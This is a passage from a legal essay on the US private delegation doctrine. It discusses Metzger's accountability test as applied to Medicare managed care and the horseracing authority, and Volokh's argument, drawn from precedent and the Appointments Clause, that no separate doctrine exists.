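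Managed care shows how the test would work. The government pays a private company a fixed sum for each patient, whatever treatment the patient receives. The company can save money by preventing illness, but also by refusing expensive treatment. By 2002 nearly 60 per cent of Medicaid patients and 12 per cent of Medicare patients were in managed care.

In *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1998), Medicare patients sued the federal health secretary over how companies refused treatment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the refusals were government action, partly because federal rules closely regulated the companies and let patients appeal to the government. It upheld an order that specified even the type size in the companies' notices. The Supreme Court vacated the decision the next year. Metzger objects that the Ninth Circuit treated the safeguards against abuse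 as grounds for imposing more constitutional obligations.

In Metzger's own analysis, the companies are the government's agents because they decide who receives care it has promised, and it pays and regulates them. Patients couldn't protect themselves by leaving, since from 2001 they could change plans only once a year, and accreditation didn't let them contest a particular refusal. Whether the delegation stands therefore depends on the appeals system, which the trial court had found too slow and poorly explained to patients. If that finding was right, the delegation fails, but the government chooses the remedy. While the case was on appeal, the government issued new rules requiring a decision within fourteen days, or seventy-two hours in urgent cases, and an independent review of refusals. Metzger thinks those rules might well be adequate, although the trial court had demanded a decision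 in five working days.

The same reasoning applies to Medicaid managed care, in which many patients must enroll. It doesn't extend to doctors who have a dispute with a Medicare managed care company, since they can join another company or treat Medicare patients outside managed care.

Four Supreme Court cases would come out as follows:

| Case | What the private body did | The Court's ruling | Result under the two-step test |
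|---|---|---|---|
| *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) | Nursing homes decided that Medicaid patients needed less care | No state action | Invalid unless patients can challenge the decision before the government |
| *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) | A publicly funded school dismissed teachers who had criticised it | No state action | Valid, because the school's power to dismiss staff did not come from the government and the state exercised some oversight |
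| *West v. Atkins* (1988) | A doctor under contract treated prisoners | State action | Invalid, because prisoners had no other doctor and no way to challenge his decisions |
| *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999) | Insurers withheld payment for injured workers' treatment | No state action | Valid at the first step, because the insurers acted for employers |

### New law built on weak precedent

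Metzger acknowledges that little federal precedent supports her. There are so few cases, she writes, that it is difficult to say a private delegation doctrine exists. *Carter Coal* survives in theory but is "all but dead in practice", and courts accept a private decision if the government formally ratifies it, "however perfunctory" the government's review. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the telephone fund fits that description well.

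She gives several reasons for the decline. After the 1930s, judges became reluctant to second-guess economic regulation. They also saw that the law routinely gives private people power over each other. When car manufacturers challenged a California law that let existing dealers demand a hearing before a rival opened nearby, the Supreme Court replied in 1978 that almost any system of private law could face the same objection. The state action doctrine then became the usual way to deal with private power.

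Metzger takes from the old cases the idea that a delegation's validity depends on its structure, especially on government oversight. She also ties validity to whether the recipient must respect constitutional rights, a connection she finds in none of those cases. She bases the requirement on the Due Process Clauses or, alternatively, on the structure of the Constitution as a whole.

She thinks her test would change private delegation doctrine little but would be "a marked departure" from the state action cases, and that the Supreme Court is unlikely to adopt it. She understates the change to private delegation doctrine. Courts today are generally satisfied if an agency can approve or reject a private decision, while she would also require a way for the affected individual to complain and eventually reach a court. Her test is a proposal for new law, and it wouldn't satisfy an originalist who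 thinks that private people can't hold federal power even if their decisions can be appealed.

### Is accountability a workable standard?

Judges would need to decide how much accountability is adequate. Metzger says they would measure safeguards against existing constitutional rights rather than their own ideas of good policy. They might have to balance those rights against a private body's freedom to run itself, but courts routinely balance interests in constitutional cases. This approach works fairly well for hearings and appeals, which have plenty of case law, but less well for judging whether people have a real choice. A family in a district with failing public schools may formally have several alternatives but be unable to afford any of them, and Metzger wavers over whether formal choice is enough in that case. She also admits that it is unclear how much information the government must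 give people before their choice counts as real.

The test might also turn ordinary government contracts into constitutional disputes. Metzger replies that a company selling goods or services for the government's own use doesn't deal with third parties on the government's behalf, so the test's first step excludes most purchasing. When a contractor does act for the government, the defendant is usually the government and the remedy is usually a better procedure. That removes much of the danger to contractors, but Metzger accepts that courts would still scrutinise many arrangements that now seem unproblematic and would strike some of them down. Grants are particularly difficult, because a grant may support a charity's independent work or pay it to do the government's.

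Another worry is that when many bodies share responsibility, no one ends up responsible. Michaels, in *Privatization's Pretensions*, reports that critics of contracting out fear contractors will abuse their discretion and evade oversight. Galperin (2024) argues that private environmental governance often lacks democratic practices and, more seriously, can weaken the public's control over decisions. This is a problem for Freeman, because a combination of contracts, professional norms and inspections doesn't establish who must act when all of them fail. Metzger has a better answer, because under her test the injured person can sue the government for having delegated power without safeguards. But that provides only legal accountability, which doesn't help a voter who dislikes a private body's lawful policy.

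### The test applied to horseracing

HISA would easily trigger Metzger's closer scrutiny because the Authority regulates third parties, and trainers can't choose a different regulator. If Sutton is right that the FTC may direct the Authority's enforcement work, the Authority looks like the FTC's agent even if the FTC never gives an order. Agency is harder to establish if Duncan is right that the FTC has no such power, but the Authority would still face scrutiny because fining and suspending people for breaking federal rules is plainly governmental.

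The penalties would probably survive the second step. Metzger writes that when a government delegates enforcement, accountability may require a completely fresh review, and HISA provides one, followed by court review. Duncan objected that this review comes too late, but on Metzger's approach the delay is a defect only if it keeps the trainer from enforcing constitutional limits in time to matter.

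Timing still matters, because a suspended trainer can lose business during an appeal. Metzger would require immediate review where someone urgently needs public assistance, and a person who can't work could make a similar argument. HISA's defence therefore depends on officials' power to put a penalty on hold. If they routinely refused to use it, or took months to decide, a trainer would have a good case against the scheme as applied. A facial challenge to the penalties would probably fail, as it did in the Sixth Circuit.

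The Authority's lawsuits are also easier to defend under this approach than under the subordination test, because a judge hears the defendant before ordering anything. But Metzger worries about private enforcers who sue out of spite or racial prejudice. If the Constitution does not bind the Authority, a defendant sued for such a reason might have no constitutional defense.

Searches are the weakest part of HISA under Metzger's test. If investigators search someone's barn and find nothing, that person has no penalty to appeal, and HISA provides no way to complain to the FTC. The person might sue for trespass, but the suit could fail because registration requires people to accept the Authority's rules. Unless some other remedy exists, the search power would be invalid under Metzger's test until the government added one. A complaints procedure with access to a court might be enough, and the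 FTC could create it by rule if Sutton is right about the agency's powers. If Duncan is right, Congress would probably have to amend the statute.

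## Volokh's argument that no separate doctrine exists

Metzger found so few federal cases that she hesitated to say a private delegation doctrine existed. Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, says it doesn't. He accepts that the Constitution forbids many private delegations, and he thinks it forbids the one in HISA. But in his view, the defect is always one that could also invalidate a delegation to a public body.

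Volokh developed the argument over about a decade. In *The New Private-Regulation Skepticism* (2014), he examined due process, nondelegation and antitrust challenges to private regulators, and urged courts to keep them separate. Antitrust law is relevant because state licensing boards often consist of people from the trade they license. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina board run by practising dentists could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. The concern was that competitors would use public power against their rivals, and Volokh sees the same danger in *Carter Coal*. His 2015 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed the Amtrak opinions of Thomas and Alito. After the Fifth Circuit first struck down HISA, he wrote in *The Horseracing Case and How It Misunderstands Private Delegation*, published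 on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the private doctrine "actually doesn't exist." *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023) contains the full argument.

### Three kinds of objection

Volokh sorts objections to a delegation by the reason behind them. A giver-based objection is that Congress may not give the power away. In an example he borrows from Lawson, Congress outlaws all transactions that fail to promote "goodness and niceness" and lets a commission decide what that means. Congress has given up too much power in this example, no matter who sits on the commission.

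A recipient-based objection is that Congress may delegate the power, but not to this recipient. For example, someone whom the President should have appointed but didn't can't exercise significant federal authority, even under very detailed instructions. An application-based objection is that the recipient will use the power unjustly, as when an agency pays its judges a bonus for ruling against claimants.

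| Kind of objection | Main constitutional rules | Usual repair | Why private status doesn't decide the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver-based | The ordinary nondelegation doctrine; the rule against vague laws | Narrow the power | Private and public recipients need the same intelligible principle |
| Recipient-based | The Appointments Clause; rules on removing officers; limits on what courts may hear | Choose another recipient, or appoint this one properly | A federal employee without a proper appointment fails too |
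| Application-based | The Due Process Clause | Change the pay or procedures, or add neutral review | Officials can also have a stake in their decisions |

Whether a challenge rests on due process or nondelegation matters in practice. An agency can often cure a due process problem by voluntarily adopting fair procedures. It can't cure an excessive grant of power by limiting itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that choosing those limits would itself be an exercise of the forbidden power. Due process also binds the states and can support a claim for damages, whereas the nondelegation doctrine drawn from Article I does neither.

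The Supreme Court itself separated the first two kinds in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), a case about the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines. It asked first whether Congress had given the commission enough guidance, and then whether a body within the judicial branch could hold such a power. Justice Scalia, who called the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress," dissented only on the second question.

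Volokh concedes that the categories overlap, since a rule that Congress must keep its legislative power also means that nobody else may have it. He also concedes that a rule could limit what Congress delegates to most recipients and forbid any delegation to private ones. So the categories alone don't disprove a private doctrine, and whether American law contains one depends on the cases.

### Rereading the precedents

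Volokh counts at least four times that the Supreme Court has upheld private delegations against nondelegation challenges. In one of these cases, *Currin*, the Court compared the tobacco growers' vote to a power Congress had given the President over tariffs. In *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939), the Court allowed producers of farm goods to vote on whether a federal price order would take effect. In *Butte City Water Co. v. Baker* (1905), it approved the old practice of letting miners make local rules for claims on public land.

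The remaining case, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Taylor* (1908), best supports Volokh's argument. Congress had told the American Railway Association, a private group, to choose a standard height for the drawbars that couple freight cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission then had to announce that height as law. The Court rejected the challenge in one paragraph, relying on a case about a Treasury official's power over tea imports.

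Larkin distinguishes the two farm cases because the growers could only stop regulation, not write it. Volokh answers that this distinction doesn't explain the mining and railway cases. The mining case is weaker support than he suggests, because Congress was managing the government's own land. In the railway case, a private group did write a binding rule for other people's businesses, though on a narrow technical matter.

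That leaves two decisions from the 1930s that judges quote against private delegation. The first is *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the 1935 decision on industry codes of fair competition. The Court was hostile to lawmaking by trade associations, but the associations could only propose codes. The President could reject a proposal, attach conditions or write a code himself, and the Court struck down the statute because nothing in it guided him. The Court refused unlimited power to both the trade groups and the President. The Volokh Conspiracy post concludes that the case involved no private delegation.

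The second is *Carter Coal*. The Court called the coal producers' power over their competitors "so clearly a denial of rights safeguarded by the due process clause" that earlier decisions settled the matter. It then cited *Schechter* and two zoning cases, *Eubank* and *Roberge*. *Schechter* rested on Article I, so the citations support both a due process reading and an Article I reading. But the zoning cases involved cities, so they can't have rested on Article I, and the Court's concern in them about selfish property owners matches the small coal producers' complaint.

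Volokh also argues that even if *Carter Coal* was about Article I, the statute's flaw was that it lacked an intelligible principle. It put no limit on what the large producers could demand, so it would have failed even if officials had held the power. Chief Justice Hughes, who wrote separately and relied on both Article I and due process, didn't mention private status when he discussed nondelegation.

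This is the most convincing part of the article. It shows that no Supreme Court holding before 2023 depended on a rule against delegating to private parties as such. But it can't show that later courts were wrong to develop such a rule from the language of the 1930s cases. Duncan observes that the Supreme Court relied on *Schechter*, *Carter Coal* and *Adkins* together when it described the private doctrine in 2025.

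### Self-interest, private and public

If *Carter Coal* is about self-interest, the zoning cases should show where the limit lies. In *Eubank*, the Court struck down property owners' power to impose a building line, and in *Roberge*, their power to keep out a home for the elderly poor. In *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917), decided between those cases, the Court upheld an ordinance that banned billboards on mainly residential blocks unless the owners of most of the street frontage consented. It reasoned that Chicago's owners could only lift a restriction the city had imposed, while those in *Eubank* had created one.

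Volokh treats all three as due process cases, but bias alone can't explain the different results. The owners in Chicago were just as free to act selfishly as the neighbours in *Roberge*, and both groups were deciding whether to lift a restriction. In *Roberge*, the Court explained the difference by saying that billboards can be a nuisance and a home for old people is not. So it matters what the city could have banned outright, as well as who decides. This refines Volokh's theory but doesn't support a separate private doctrine, since the neighbours were private in all three cases.

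Officials have failed the same test. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who sat as a judge received part of the fines he imposed. The Supreme Court found a due process violation without requiring the defendant to prove that the money had swayed the mayor. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a state board of independent optometrists tried to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a corporation. The Court didn't ask whether the board or its members counted as private.

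Public servants have not always been paid salaries, either. Volokh draws on the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo, who describes customs officers of the 1860s and 1870s keeping a share of the goods they seized and pressing merchants into harsh settlements over innocent mistakes. Until 1896, some federal prosecutors earned a fee for each conviction. Volokh thinks better contracts could similarly remove a private body's bad incentives. A company that runs a prison for a daily fee per inmate gains by keeping people locked up, but the government could pay it for low reoffending instead.

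The Amtrak litigation is Volokh's best example. After the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak was governmental, the case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which struck the scheme down again in 2016. The statute told Amtrak to maximise its profits while helping to write standards for freight railways that competed with it for track. The court held that this violated due process whether Amtrak was public or private, so it no longer needed the private nondelegation doctrine to reach the same result as in 2013.

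### Where private status helps

Volokh argues that two existing rules make private delegation easier, one of which is the state action doctrine. A private body that doesn't count as government owes nobody a hearing under the Due Process Clause and can dismiss staff for political reasons. Metzger saw this as the central problem with privatisation. Volokh agrees that it may be a good policy argument against contracting out, but says it can't be a constitutional one, because fewer constitutional rules apply to the arrangement. He comes closer to Metzger's view when he adds that fewer procedures also mean fewer limits on what the body may do, so an already broad delegation might fail for lack of an intelligible principle.

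The other rule concerns people who work for the government occasionally. In decisions of 1868, 1879 and 1890, the Supreme Court treated an officer as someone with "continuing and permanent" duties. A surgeon who examined pensioners when asked was therefore not an officer, and neither was a merchant who appraised imports in particular disputes. On this reasoning, people who bring informers' suits probably need no appointment. Duncan instead justifies such suits by the government's control over them. Under the modern False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on the government, federal lawyers can take over a case, veto a settlement or have the suit dismissed. The FTC has no comparable power over the Authority.

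Volokh dislikes the exception and would require an appointment for anyone with significant federal power, however briefly they hold it.

Private status can also count against a recipient of delegated power. Congress may give the President open-ended authority over military and foreign affairs because he already has some power there. The same grant to a private military company would be invalid. This resembles Alito's argument that private bodies lack the executive's own power, but Volokh confines it to a few subjects. The President has no inherent power over meat inspection, so Volokh would treat a company in that field the same as an agency with identical instructions. Alito could reply that carrying out any statute takes some discretion, and that the Constitution gives this discretion to the executive branch. Volokh answers that a proper appointment would bring the private person into that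 branch. He suspects that he disagrees with Alito and Thomas largely about labels.

### How far the doctrine is a myth

The argument had a mixed reception in *Consumers' Research*. In her concurrence, Justice Jackson adopted Volokh's scepticism and found nothing in the constitutional text to support a flat bar on private delegation. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, cited Volokh's brief on due process and appointments but left both questions open. The majority treated private delegation as a separate wrong and asked whether the private non-profit that runs the telephone fund was subordinate to the FCC.

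After that decision, "myth" is a poor description of what courts do. They require private bodies to be subordinate to an agency, a test they don't apply to agencies themselves, and the Fifth Circuit struck down part of a federal statute on that ground alone. Volokh can still make the narrower claim that the test has no constitutional source of its own. The Supreme Court hasn't named one, and because it upheld the telephone fund, it didn't have to say what would follow if a private body were not subordinate.

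Volokh's categories can also account for most of what the subordination test achieves, because a private body that passes that test will tend to pass his tests too. An agency's power to revise a private proposal limits the private body's power. If the proposal binds nobody until an official approves it, its author is probably not exercising significant authority and needs no appointment. Review by a neutral official also usually cures bias.

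The two approaches differ when a private party is impartial, has clear instructions and makes the final decision. The railway association of 1908 is one example, if its members had nothing to gain from one drawbar height over another. That arrangement would be invalid under the subordination test as Duncan states it, because the commission could not reject the association's choice, yet the Supreme Court upheld it and has never overruled the case. Another example is a private arbitrator whom the government hires for a single dispute, who might need no appointment under the old cases on occasional work. But the D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that the arbitrator in the Amtrak statute did need one, which suggests that judges may apply that exception narrowly.

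Volokh is describing current federal law, and he acknowledges that a legal system can have a rule specifically against delegating government power to private parties. Israel's Supreme Court held private prisons unconstitutional simply because they were private, regardless of how well they treated inmates. Texas and Rhode Island have private nondelegation doctrines under their state constitutions. He thinks federal courts would be unwise to follow these examples, because a flat rule would endanger useful arrangements along with bad ones.

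### Whether other clauses can do the work

HISA is a difficult case for anyone who thinks the doctrine is redundant. In June 2026, as in the 2024 judgment that the Supreme Court had vacated, Duncan rejected the due process and Appointments Clause challenges and relied on private nondelegation alone. If he is right on all three points, the private doctrine prohibits a delegation that the other clauses allow.

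The horsemen argued that HISA violated due process by letting people in the industry regulate their competitors, as in *Carter Coal*. The claim failed because the trial court found that they had not shown that the directors had a financial interest in doing so. Volokh's approach would not have required proof that a director had favoured anyone, but it does require an interest that could tempt the director to do so. With its outsider majority and conflict-of-interest rules, the Authority's board looks much less vulnerable to this claim than the coal producers' scheme. Due process might still help against an individual investigator with a stake in a case. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), the Supreme Court would not let a company's lawyer prosecute the company's opponent for contempt, because a prosecutor makes too many choices that no judge sees.

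Volokh relies instead on the Appointments Clause. He thinks the Fifth Circuit reached the right result in 2022 for the wrong reason. In his view, HISA gives the Authority enough guidance to satisfy the ordinary nondelegation doctrine, but its directors exercise significant federal power without a proper appointment. Since the statute doesn't let the President alone or a department head choose them, each would need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Appointing the Authority as a body wouldn't satisfy the Clause, because a corporation can change its directors and staff without asking the President.

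Volokh made this argument to the Fifth Circuit in a brief for the Reason Foundation (2023) and five other think tanks. Wurman, who defends founding-era nondelegation, had already made it in the trial court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The trial judge rejected it because the Authority was private. Shapiro (2023), whose Manhattan Institute joined the brief, describes Volokh's answer that anyone who exercises significant federal power on an ongoing basis is an officer. The Authority's work is ongoing, with 3,307 enforcement rulings on its website when Duncan counted them in June 2026.

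Duncan first asks under *Lebron* whether the Authority is part of the government, and stops when he finds that it isn't, whereas Volokh first asks what the directors do. Oddly, under Duncan's approach, the government's failure to appoint the directors helps make the Authority private, and its private status then means that the government doesn't have to appoint them. Duncan relies on the private nondelegation doctrine to stop Congress from exploiting this. Volokh would solve the problem under the Appointments Clause, which would make a private nondelegation doctrine unnecessary.

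Precedent doesn't settle which of them is right. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that being a contractor doesn't by itself exempt anyone from the clause. Chief Justice Marshall, sitting as a trial judge in 1823, treated a man as an officer even though he had apparently only contracted to supervise fortifications. But the Supreme Court has often described officers as a higher rank of federal employee, and in 2021 it listed contractors among the "lesser functionaries" below them. Volokh discounts these remarks because nearly all the people in those cases were plainly federal employees, but he admits that the question is open.

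His reading could be harsher on HISA than Duncan's. The Fifth Circuit left the Authority's rulemaking in place, but a finding that no director was validly appointed would cast doubt on it. The Authority might still be able to draft rules, because the Office of Legal Counsel does not count people as officers if their acts have no legal effect until an official approves them. Congress could fix the statute under Duncan's reading by putting the FTC in charge of enforcement, and under Volokh's by changing how the directors are appointed.

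The argument has continued to attract support. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, a Cato Institute post of 3 December, argues that the directors must be appointed as federal officers are because Congress gave their private body government power. Volokh (2024), in *Amici Curiae Brief of Reason Foundation and Goldwater Institute*, had already asked the Supreme Court to decide the appointments and private delegation questions together. The Reason Foundation warned in its summary of the brief that the Sixth Circuit case was poorly suited to deciding both because that court had never considered the Appointments Clause. Oklahoma's 2026 petition also comes from the Sixth Circuit, so the Supreme Court could rule on subordination without reaching the clause on which Volokh's account of HISA depends.
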